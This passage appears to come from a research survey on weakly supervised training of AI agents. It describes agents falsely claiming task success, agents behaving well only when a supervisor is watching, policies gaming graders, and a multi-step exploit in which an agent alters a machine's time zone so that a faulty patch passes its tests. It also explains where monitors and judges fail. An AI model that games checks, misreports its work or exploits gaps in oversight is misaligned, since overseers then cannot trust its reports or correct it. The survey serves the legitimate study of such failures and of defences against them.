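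Current agents often claim success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service trajectories from eight families of models and found such claims in 36 per cent of the 1,730 failures. Five language-model judges tried to tell a sample of these false successes from real ones. Each judge saw the full log in one version of the test, the log without its closing message in another, and only the user's requests and the tool outputs in a third. Other versions added a checklist or the full task specification. In every version, judges had at most a 65 per cent chance of rating a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

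The logs did contain useful evidence. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on examples with known outcomes, scored 83 per cent by the same measure on tasks it had not seen. In an easier test, it did almost as well on logs with the closing message removed as on the closing message alone. A weak supervisor would not have known outcomes to train on, so the classifier doesn't solve weak supervision, but its success suggests that the judges failed to use information in the logs. The judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion. In a second set of tasks, where they saw only a list of the agent's actions, they were more likely to accept longer and more complex lists.

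The log can also include the agent's written reasoning. Mohammadi cites earlier research in which monitors that read the reasoning far outperformed those that saw only actions and outputs. But reasoning can mislead a supervisor. In Advani's customer-service trajectories, the model with the highest rate of false success (79 per cent of its failures) used its reasoning to justify a claim of completion instead of checking it. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, excludes private reasoning because it may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that visible reasoning can omit part of what an agent does, though less often in longer runs. An experimenter can measure the value of reasoning text by having the same supervisor judge the same trajectories with and without it, and should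 repeat the comparison as the agent trains.

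## Experiments in small simulated worlds, and how far they carry over to language-model agents

In a small simulated world, researchers can change what a supervisor sees and repeat the comparison throughout training with very little compute. The same experiments quickly come to require a lot of compute with a language-model agent. The most common kind of small world is the gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Its rules fit in a short program, so researchers can often compute the best possible policy exactly. They can also train hundreds of agents, make the task as long as they like, and choose what the supervisor sees at each step.

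The main limitation is that an agent trained from scratch in such a world has no prior knowledge, so it has no existing abilities for a weak supervisor to elicit. Small worlds can therefore test incentives (which behaviour a reward favours) and learning dynamics (whether training finds that behaviour, and how fast), but not elicitation. Two studies from 2026 replaced the untrained agent with a language model, which does have prior knowledge.

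### The AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine simulated worlds of at most 10 by 10 cells. Each has a proxy reward, used to train the agent, and a true score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers wanted. The two differ in five of the worlds.

In the boat race, the agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per step. Moving back and forth over a single arrow tile earns 3 points every second step, for a net 50 points over 100 steps, the same as completing laps.

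In the absent-supervisor world, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. A short route crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty, but the agent only receives the penalty if a supervisor is present, which happens at random in half of the attempts. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The true score includes the penalty whenever the agent crosses the tile.

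Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both went back and forth in the boat race, and both took the short route when the supervisor was absent. They argue that such worlds are a minimal check, since an algorithm that is unsafe in them is unlikely to be safe in more complicated ones. Passing the check is much weaker evidence about how an algorithm will behave elsewhere. The suite also leaves out scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that people struggle to judge, because it was harder to express as a gridworld. The faulty reward is a fixed formula, so no weaker party judges the agent's behavior.

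### Language models in the same worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the nine worlds into text. They first tested four models from 2025, which had not been trained for the task, on 100 attempts per world, each up to 50 steps long. The models were given the grid as characters and the available moves, but the prompt did not mention the goal or the reward, partly to stop the models from recognising a published test. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in four of the worlds, using reinforcement learning that compares the attempts in a group. The table covers eight of the nine worlds.

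| World | Agents in 2017 | Language models without training | Language models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Went back and forth | Mixed: one looped, one completed laps | Went back and forth at every size |
| Absent supervisor | Took the short route when unwatched | Took the short route, watched or not | High reward, lower true score |
| Pushable box | Pushed it where it could not be recovered | Usually did the same | Not tested |
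| Tomato watering | Used a bucket that made dry plants look watered | Reward exceeded true score in three of four models | Not tested |
| Off-switch | A2C disabled it, Rainbow did not | Poor scores, or good ones by accident | Not tested |
| Lava that moves | Failed | Mostly failed | Succeeded |
| Island | Reached the goal, but often entered the water while learning | Nearly solved | Mostly headed for the water |
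| Whisky that causes random moves | Rainbow drank it | Nearly solved | Not tested |

Many of the original failures reappear, but the results without training are weak evidence of reward hacking because the models did not know the reward. GPT-5-mini's loop in the boat race earned only 9.4 of a possible 25 points in 50 steps, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by completing laps, so the supposed exploit was a poor way to get reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's true score rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps, so part of its failure came from not knowing the task.

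On the absent-supervisor test, GPT-5-mini had an average reward of 28.1 and a true score of 13.4. An agent that always takes the short route would have a similar gap, about 15 points, because the reward omits a 30-point penalty in half of the attempts. The gap is therefore not enough to show that GPT-5-mini exploited the supervisor's absence, and Çağatan and Zhao report that the models took the short route regardless of supervision.

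Good scores could be just as misleading. In the off-switch world, an interruption tile marked "I" sometimes stops the agent, and a safe agent doesn't disable it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a high true score there because it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked into it. In the lava world, GPT-5-mini sometimes failed because it miscounted columns of text. So prior knowledge can produce passes and failures that have little to do with safety.

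The trained models are better evidence. Before training, all four sizes scored near the bottom in all four worlds. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to earn about 22 of the possible 25 points, but their true score was near 0, while completing laps would have given a true score of about 50. In the absent-supervisor world, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 25 and a true score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and a true score of about 25.

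Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower at the larger size, but the rounded figures here give a gap of 15 at both sizes. The two models probably differed in strategy. An agent that always takes the short route loses 15 points on average to the penalty, so its reward cannot exceed 35. The larger model's reward of 40 means that it mostly avoided the penalty when watched, and its gap of 15 means that it still took the short route when unwatched. The smaller model's scores are consistent with an agent that ignored the supervisor. If so, only the larger model had learned the original failure of behaving well under supervision and badly without it. This is tentative, since the 14-billion-parameter runs in this world and the boat race stopped before they had converged. The experiments of Pan et al. (2022), covered in the next section, test the effect of an agent's capability more directly.

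The paper attributes the failures to poor exploration, meaning the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they tried the intended one. Finer credit assignment, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history and a bonus for varied outputs did not help. But even an agent that had explored everything would have no reason to prefer the intended behaviour in the boat race, where laps earn no more reward than the loop, or in the absent-supervisor world, where the safe route earns less when nobody is watching. The remedies could not be expected to work while the reward stayed the same.

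Exploration better explains the results on the island, where the proxy reward and the true score are identical. The models apparently mistook water for the goal, because entering either ends the attempt. Ending the attempt quickly also avoids the 1-point penalty for further steps, so training reinforced the mistake. Only one run, with the largest model, produced an agent that reliably reached the goal.

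### Learning from a supervisor who is usually absent

*Gradient Routing* (2024) studies a method for controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples. One of its experiments tests whether the method can stop an agent from exploiting gaps in supervision. The agent moves on a 5-by-5 grid and is supposed to reach a square called Diamond rather than one called Ghost. An attempt ends when it reaches either square or after 32 steps. Each of the two squares is independently under oversight with probability *p*, and the agent can see which ones are. If it reaches a square without oversight, the trainer learns that it reached one of the two but not which one.

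The simplest reward is −1 for reaching Ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching a special square otherwise, multiplied by 0.97 for each step taken. Suppose Ghost is two steps away and Diamond is five. Without oversight, reaching Ghost earns about 0.94 and reaching Diamond about 0.86, so the agent does better by going to Ghost. Agents trained on this reward eventually learned to go to Ghost whenever it was unmonitored and closer than Diamond.

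The alternative network has two parts, one for each special square, and a gate that mixes their outputs. Reaching either square earns +1. When the trainer knows which square the agent reached, it updates only that square's part and trains the gate to use it. When the trainer doesn't know, it updates the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers switch off the Ghost part. For the method to work, most of what the agent learns from unlabelled visits to Diamond must also end up in the Diamond part.

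Each run used 328 million steps, which would be far too many for a language-model agent. *Gradient Routing* reports that its method performed about as well with 5 per cent oversight as the other methods did with six times as much oversight. Training only on attempts with a known outcome failed below 40 per cent oversight, even with very long training, because those attempts are not a random sample. When the researchers labelled a random 10 per cent of attempts, ordinary training needed three to four times as many steps to match gradient routing, but eventually did better. The gradient-routed agent rarely went to Ghost on purpose, but it would walk into Ghost if Ghost lay on the shortest path to Diamond.

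In a published critique, researchers reran the gradient routing experiment and found that a much simpler method does about as well. Training on the simple reward first improves the agent's true performance, then worsens it as the agent learns to exploit the missing oversight. The researchers therefore held out some of the labelled attempts, trained on the rest, and kept the checkpoint that did best on the held-out attempts. This was slightly worse than gradient routing at 1 per cent oversight and roughly as good across other levels. For the comparison across other levels, they read the original scores off a chart, so small differences there are unreliable.

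Early stopping can detect a decline only if the decline also shows up under oversight. An agent that behaved perfectly when watched and badly otherwise would pass the check, so the method's success may depend on agents getting worse in both situations at once.

The critics also argue that the experiment is closer to semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a few attempts have reliable labels and the rest have poor ones. In weak-to-strong supervision, all the labels come from a supervisor who may be wrong. This objection seems right, and it applies to both methods, because one uses correct labels to guide learning and the other uses them to choose a checkpoint. The experiment is still useful for studying partial observation, although its agent, unlike the one in the MONA study's camera gridworld, cannot itself block the supervisor's view.

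### Whether the agent learned the task or a shortcut

An agent can earn a high reward without understanding its task, and a low reward doesn't show what went wrong. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses hidden automata to tell these cases apart. An automaton is a machine with a few states and a table of how each symbol moves it from one state to another. In the simplest example, parity, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

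An attempt is a sequence of symbols. At each step, with probability *c* (one half in most experiments), the agent chooses the symbol. Otherwise the environment chooses it at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state, which for parity means an even number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

Because the table is known, a program can compute the best possible success rate by working backwards from the end. If V(q, r) is the chance of success from state q with r steps left, and δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a, then

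V(q, r) = c · max<sub>a</sub> V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · mean<sub>a</sub> V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

For parity, the agent can guarantee success if it controls the last step and has a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. The optimal success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 67 per cent of the optimum. Using an exact optimum avoids the problem of a ceiling model that stopped training too soon, although a study of PGR would still need a ceiling model to measure how much performance is lost by training on the weak reward.

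The second measurement is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the true state from the network's internal activations. As a control, Allchin trained the same kind of network directly on the correct states, and it learned them perfectly. This kind of network is therefore large enough to hold the state, so a failed probe after reinforcement learning means that the reward did not teach the state.

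Two tasks show why both reward and probe accuracy need to be measured. On one, which required the sequence to end in 1000, the agent earned 41 per cent of the optimal reward, and the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common state. On the other, a checksum for product barcodes, the agent earned about 18 per cent, and the probe was only 3 points more accurate than guessing. Both agents earned low rewards, but the first played badly despite having the necessary information, while the second had never learned the state.

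The training algorithm also made a large difference. On parity, A2C did no better than random play even with five times the usual training, while a stronger algorithm, PPO, reached about 80 per cent of the optimum. The reward was always correct here, so faulty supervision did not cause A2C's failure, but in an experiment on weak supervision a similar failure could easily be blamed on the supervisor.

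Allchin then tested 153 new random automata, with five training runs on each. In 103 of them, no symbol ever merges two states, so the agent has to keep track of the whole sequence. The probe failed on 86 of these 103 and on 20 of the other 50. Only 2 of the 106 failures reached 85 per cent of the optimal reward, and the median was 48 per cent. In this setting, then, agents that failed to learn the state usually earned low reward rather than finding a successful shortcut.

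Credit assignment is a likely reason. On parity, a single random symbol after an action makes even and odd equally likely, so the action no longer affects the average reward. An action ten steps before the end affects the result only if the agent controls all ten remaining steps, which happens about once in a thousand attempts. This assumes a policy that does not yet react to later symbols. A better policy can cancel out a random symbol with its next choice, but the agent has to learn to do that first.

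A smaller test with language models gave a different result. Allchin replaced the symbols with arbitrary words so that Qwen2.5 could not recognise the puzzle, and did not let it write out its reasoning. On one task with five states and eight steps, a probe of the 3-billion-parameter model was right 61 per cent of the time before any further training, against 20 per cent by chance. With 24 steps, its accuracy was close to chance. Pretraining had therefore given the model some of what an untrained network would have to learn from reward, but only for short sequences.

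In another task, five of six training runs reached roughly the optimal reward at some point. Four of the five then collapsed to below random play, and the fifth fell back to its earlier level. Allchin probed two collapsed checkpoints, and both still contained much of the information about the state, so training had ruined the agent's choices without removing that information. No run had both high reward and a failed probe. For a pretrained agent, it is useful to compare probe results from before and after further training, because a successful probe afterwards may reflect knowledge the model already had.

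### Choosing between small worlds and language-model environments

The table compares these worlds with repository coding and with WebShop and ScienceWorld, two of the environments that Ye and colleagues used.

| | Small world, agent trained from scratch | Small world, language model | WebShop or ScienceWorld | Repository coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Adjustable, 4 to 128 steps in these studies | 8 to 50 steps in these studies | A few to several dozen actions | Often 20 to 60 turns, sometimes over 100 |
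| Cost | Very low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Known optimum | Usually exact | Usually exact | Top score known, best policy unknown | Unknown, and some tasks are unsolvable |
| Prior knowledge | None | Some, and it can mislead | Substantial | Extensive |
| Contamination | None | Possible, less so with new symbols | Possible | Documented |
| Exploits | Planted by designers | Planted by designers | Mostly flaws in the simulator or its scoring | Flaws in tests and access that designers missed |
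| Question it can answer | Which behaviour does the reward favour, and does training find it? | How does prior knowledge change what training finds? | Can weak supervision elicit an ability over several steps? | Does supervision hold up on realistic work? |

The difference in cost largely determines what researchers can test. One of Allchin's standard runs used about 384,000 attempts, and the test on random automata needed 765 runs. A single run of that size would cost about $1.5 million at the roughly $4 per attempt that Zhang and colleagues paid for long language-model tasks. Experiments that need many seeds or many levels of oversight are therefore more practical in small worlds, while researchers studying coding agents may be able to test only a few conditions.

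Small worlds also limit what researchers can learn about exploits. The designers of the boat race put the loop there, so researchers can test whether an agent takes a known exploit, but not what it would find in a system that nobody had deliberately made faulty. A repository offers many more possible exploits, such as the altered time zone in the invoice example, but it is also harder to tell whether an agent that behaved well there resisted an exploit or never came across one.

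Experiments in small simulated worlds and experiments on language-model agents work best together when the supervisor makes the same errors in both. A researcher could measure how often a small model wrongly passes each type of bad coding attempt, then build a gridworld whose reward is wrong at the same rates. Gridworld runs take little compute, so the researcher could use them to predict when the true score should start to fall, then test that prediction with a few runs of a pretrained coding agent. If the results differed greatly from the prediction, that would be a reason to examine what the agent had learned in pretraining.

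## Experiments in which a weak reward trains a strong policy

In the boat race, the designers knew in advance where the reward was wrong. When the reward comes from a model trained on somebody's judgements, nobody knows where all its errors are, but the policy can still learn to exploit them. The true score then often rises before it falls, a pattern researchers call reward over-optimisation.

Suppose a small model scores the invoice agent's patches and has learned from its training data that longer explanations go with better repairs. At first the patches vary a lot in quality and the small model tends to score the good ones higher, so reinforcing high scorers improves the agent. Once nearly all the patches are competent, the differences in score depend more on the length of the explanation, and training mostly makes explanations longer. Eventually they are far longer than any in the small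 model's training data. At those lengths, a longer explanation no longer indicates a better repair but still raises the score, so training keeps lengthening explanations even when this makes the repair worse.

### The curve from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges and supplied the true score. The team used its labels for about 90,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on each proxy's scores.

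They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one takes answers from the trained policy, works out how many times more likely each has become since training began, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With d = √KL, the gain in true score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The true score peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. The gain falls to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. The table uses invented values, with α = 1 in both rows.

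| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 20 | 100 | 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true score, β = 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 0.79 | −1.25 |
| Gain in true score, β = 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.46 | 3.09 | 2.81 |

Larger proxy reward models had a lower β but nearly the same α. The two rows therefore resemble a smaller and a larger reward model. They barely differ until the policy has moved some distance, so a short trial run may not reveal which of two reward models will remain reliable in longer training. The formula was fitted to data rather than derived from theory, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails close to the starting point.

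### What later experiments confirmed and changed

The 2022 formula also fits training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons. With GPT-4's judgments as the true score, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only weakness that training exploited.

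Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove that, with M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Raising K helps only until it reaches about log M, because beyond that point the comparisons contain too little information to identify better answers. In their experiments, the peak gain followed √log M closely as M increased from 600 to 300,000. This 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only 40 per cent, so collecting more judgements from a weak supervisor improves the result slowly, even if the judgements are all correct. These experiments selected or reweighted finished answers and did not train a policy.

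A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language-model judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two short stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the true score. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at a rating of 961, while the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The team also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

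*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives another reason why accuracy is not enough. If a reward model ranks answers correctly but gives them all similar scores, the policy improves slowly. A less accurate model with more varied scores can then produce a better policy in the same training time. In some cases, training on a proxy even worked better than training on the true reward. Test accuracy may therefore rank weak supervisors in the wrong order, so researchers comparing them should train a policy on each.

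### Random errors and exploitable errors

Gao and colleagues also explain why random error alone should not make the true score fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy are then, on average, 1 point above average on the true score. The policy improves by only half as much as the proxy reward indicates, but further training never makes it worse. The fall must therefore come from noise that isn't normally distributed or from errors that depend on what the policy does. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

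Aouad and colleagues tested random error by changing 33.6 per cent of the preference labels. The peak gain still followed √log M, though less closely. However, their method mostly changed labels where the two answers were nearly equally good, and those mistakes do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with reversed rewards that is stronger evidence that training can tolerate random error, because it trained a policy.

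By contrast, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an error that the policy could trigger. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so the policy apologised persistently and training collapsed.

An overall error rate does not distinguish these cases. One supervisor of the invoice agent might give a random 20 per cent of patches the wrong verdict. Another might always be right, except that it passes any patch whose description mentions a full test run, as 5 per cent of the bad patches do at first. The second supervisor has a much higher Youden's index, 0.95 compared with 0.6. But if training teaches the agent to mention a full test run every time, the second supervisor passes every patch and its index falls to 0, while the first supervisor's stays at 0.6 whatever the agent writes. An experiment that adds random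 errors to correct rewards therefore probably underestimates the harm a real weak model would do. It is better to use the weak model's own verdicts and check which features of an attempt predict its mistakes.

### Whether stronger policies exploit a reward more

A stronger policy might find exploits that a weaker one misses, but it can also earn more reward by doing the task as intended. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the effect of policy strength in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents from scratch in simulators of road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment and an Atari game, using nine deliberately faulty rewards. Some rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and some covered only part of the environment. They varied the agents' network size by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. With five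 of the nine rewards, larger networks earned a lower true score, and in four of these cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

In one traffic task, the true score depended on average journey time, while the proxy reward depended on average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their car onto the motorway with little disruption. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the other traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck. Longer training could also lower the true score. With one faulty reward in the Atari game, the true score improved at first and then declined.

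In most cases the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated even after training, so a positive correlation does not rule out exploitation. One of the five cases, the insulin task, is debatable because the proxy reward measured the risk to the patient's health, while the true score was the cost of treatment. The larger networks reduced the risk at greater expense, and many people would say they did the job better.

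Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and got a different result. The larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same. They tested only two sizes, and their comparison differs from Pan and colleagues' in ways that could explain the disagreement. Pan and colleagues mostly compared agents at the end of training, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting points. Also, a small network that starts untrained may never learn to stop a car at the right moment, while both of the language models could already write fluently.

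Two studies from 2026 tested more policy sizes or different judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini rewarded answers to medical questions for meeting a list of criteria, and a panel of other judges checked its verdicts. Raychev and colleagues varied the policy's size with both kinds of judge.

| Study | Policies | Source of reward | Effect of a larger policy |
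|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Networks trained from scratch | Hand-written formulas | Lower true score with five of nine rewards |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion parameters | Learned reward models | Smaller gain, about the same over-optimisation |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | 7, 14 and 32 billion | GPT-4o-mini | Higher true score, similar growth in wrongly credited criteria |
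| Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judges | 4 and 8 billion | Trained judges | True score peaked near step 130 instead of step 320 |
| Raychev and colleagues, verdict-only judges | 0.6 to 8 billion | Trained judges | Higher true score |

No general rule fits all these results. The medical study suggests that a larger policy can do better overall and still exploit its supervisor as much as a small one does. In that study, training to the end instead of stopping at the best checkpoint lowered the panel's reward by less than 2 per cent. The earlier peak with reasoning judges may mean that the larger policy exploited them more, or only that it changed faster per step. A study could separate these explanations by training at least three sizes of policy on the same weak reward and plotting the true score against both training steps and KL divergence. Researchers can also find out what a strong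 policy could do by deliberately training it to exploit the reward, as later stress tests do.

### Refreshing the reward with new judgements

If the true score falls because the policy has moved beyond the reward model's training data, one remedy is to collect judgements of the policy's current work and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that if k reward models each guide an equal part of the distance d, with the same α and β, the final gain rises by βd log k. With β = 0.4, a policy that moves a distance of 12 gains almost nothing from one reward model but 6.7 from four. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it is probably too optimistic, because each new reward model has to score a policy that is already harder to judge.

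Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models on tasks where an expert can judge the work but has time to review only a small part of it. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. During training, a copy of the policy's starting model graded the work. The expert periodically criticised and scored a sample of recent work, and the researchers used this feedback to improve the grader by rewriting its prompt or fine-tuning it.

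The ceiling is the score each policy reached when trained directly on up to about 100,000 of the expert's scores. This training raised story scores by 39 points out of 100 and plan scores by 18. The percentages below express improvement over the policy's score before training as a share of that gain.

| Method | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grader, at the best checkpoint found | 8% | 39% |
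| Improving the policy's prompt, with no training | 0% | 25% |
| Grader updated through its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on a smaller set of critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on a larger set | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Updating the prompt did not beat the fixed grader on the plans, and on both tasks updates after the first helped little. Fine-tuning worked much better, but only with the written critiques. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the most successful method. A grader trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores.

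The best evidence for refreshing the grader comes from Ye and Benton, who restarted training on the stories with graders from different rounds. The second and third graders could produce the full gain, but the first, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, could not. The later graders had also seen more expert judgements in total, so the benefit may not have come entirely from the newer stories.

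The expert in this study was much stronger than the policy, so the results apply when good supervision is scarce, not when the supervisor cannot judge the work. The expert's scores also served as the true score, so exploiting the expert's errors would have looked like real progress. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They also stopped the ceiling runs by hand when the outputs became too repetitive, so "100 per cent" does not mean the best the policy could do.

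Refreshing the reward also cannot correct mistakes that a weak supervisor repeats. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a policy and an evaluator adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

### Other remedies

Combining several reward models should help when they make different mistakes. A cautious version uses their lowest score, or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement, so the policy gains little by exploiting only one model. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduced over-optimisation, though one concluded that they do not eliminate it. Ye and Benton simply averaged repeated gradings of the same work, which improved agreement with the expert. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, and the frontier judges that Gupta and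 Joshi discuss had most of their errors in common.

Developers also often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, to keep the policy close to its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the true score. It affected the true score in the same way as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A small divergence does not guarantee safety either, because a small, targeted change to a policy can greatly alter its behaviour.

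Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limit the direction in which training can move the model, instead of how far. They first train the model for a few steps on correct examples and record how its weights change. They then use a standard decomposition to split this change into directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along the top one, five or ten directions.

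The test used Qwen2.5-3B and mathematics problems that contained a planted loophole. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. Its true score peaked at 0.51 but had dropped to 0.00 after two passes through the data. Two other methods, which make updates smoother, had also dropped to 0.00 by then. With the restricted directions, the true score was between 0.51 and 0.53 at the same point. Every run included a small KL penalty, but it did not prevent the drop under ordinary reinforcement learning.

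The effect is large, but it comes from a preliminary study of one model and one loophole. With five or ten directions, the method only delayed exploitation. It also needs correct examples, which may not exist for work that the supervisor cannot judge. If a weak supervisor provided the examples, the "trusted" directions might include its errors. Restricting the updates might also prevent a strong agent from learning anything much different from the examples, although in this test the restricted runs had slightly higher peak scores than ordinary training.

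### From single answers to long trajectories

All the language model experiments in this section rewarded single answers. Pan and colleagues' traffic and COVID simulations lasted 200 to 270 steps, but their agents were small networks with no pretraining, and their rewards were formulas instead of a weak supervisor's judgements. Deng and colleagues suggest that exploitation may be more pronounced over many steps, but they leave the question to future work.

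The 2022 curve may not keep its shape, because KL divergence adds up over a trajectory. If the invoice agent's policy drifts by 0.5 at each of 40 steps, the total is 20, although no single step has changed much. If the policy used to change the test machine's time zone in 1 per cent of attempts and now always does, this adds only log 100, or 4.6, but it could ruin every repair. A KL limit chosen for single answers could therefore block a lot of harmless drift and still allow a decisive exploit. The next section covers exploits that need several actions to work together, which may be even harder for a supervisor to notice.

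Refreshing the reward would also take far more expert time for a coding agent than for stories. Ye and Benton's fine-tuning runs on stories that needed the fewest expert judgements began with 3,000, each of a text of about 1,000 words. At half an hour per trajectory, 3,000 judgements of a coding agent would take 1,500 hours before the first update.

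## Experiments on assigning reward to single steps of a long task

An outcome reward needs one judgement per attempt, but it doesn't depend on how the agent reaches the result, so the invoice agent may use a method its supervisor would have forbidden. Step rewards give more information about which actions helped, but eight attempts of 50 steps each then need 400 judgements instead of eight.

Small error rates add up when a judge assesses every step of a long task. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of good steps and its errors are independent, it flags at least one step in 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 64 per cent, of faultless 50-step trajectories. Reducing this to 5 per cent would require an error rate of about 0.1 per cent per step. The flags are also hard to act on because many are false. If a 50-step trajectory contains one bad step, which the judge catches 80 per cent of the time, the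 judge raises an average of 0.98 false flags and 0.8 correct ones.

The harm depends on how training uses a flag. If one flag fails the whole trajectory, training loses nearly two-thirds of the faultless attempts. If a flag lowers only the reward for the flagged step, and training doesn't pass the penalty on to other steps, 49 out of 50 good steps still get the right signal on average. A weak supervisor's step scores may therefore range from useful to nearly useless, depending on the training algorithm.

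### Rewarding each step only for itself

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method that keeps the rewards for different steps apart. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training looks only at the current step, while a supervisor estimates how useful that step will be for the rest of the task. The method targets one of two kinds of reward hacking:

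- In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes an undesired action that itself receives a high reward.
- In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps and gets a high return, and at least two of the steps were necessary together but insufficient alone.

A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating for one reply is an example of the first kind, and the invoice agent's altered time zone is an example of the second. Changing the time zone earns no reward by itself, but it lets the faulty patch pass tests that it would fail on an unaltered machine.

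At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the current reward plus all expected later rewards:

r<sub>i</sub> + E[r<sub>i+1</sub> + … + r<sub>T</sub>]

MONA maximises only

r<sup>I</sup><sub>i</sub> + r<sup>A</sup><sub>i</sub>

where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the supervisor's approval. To train a neural network this way, the researchers cut each recorded trajectory into one-step episodes and then apply the usual algorithm.

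Suppose the supervisor gives 0.6 for writing a test that reproduces the wrong date and 0.1 for changing the time zone. If the time-zone change later makes the tests pass, ordinary reinforcement learning credits it with 1.1, while MONA leaves it at 0.1. The supervisor only has to see no reason why the change would help, even if it doesn't recognise the change as a trick. Step rewards alone don't have this effect, because most process supervision still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent therefore learns steps that look good to the judge and also bring about a high final reward, by whatever means.

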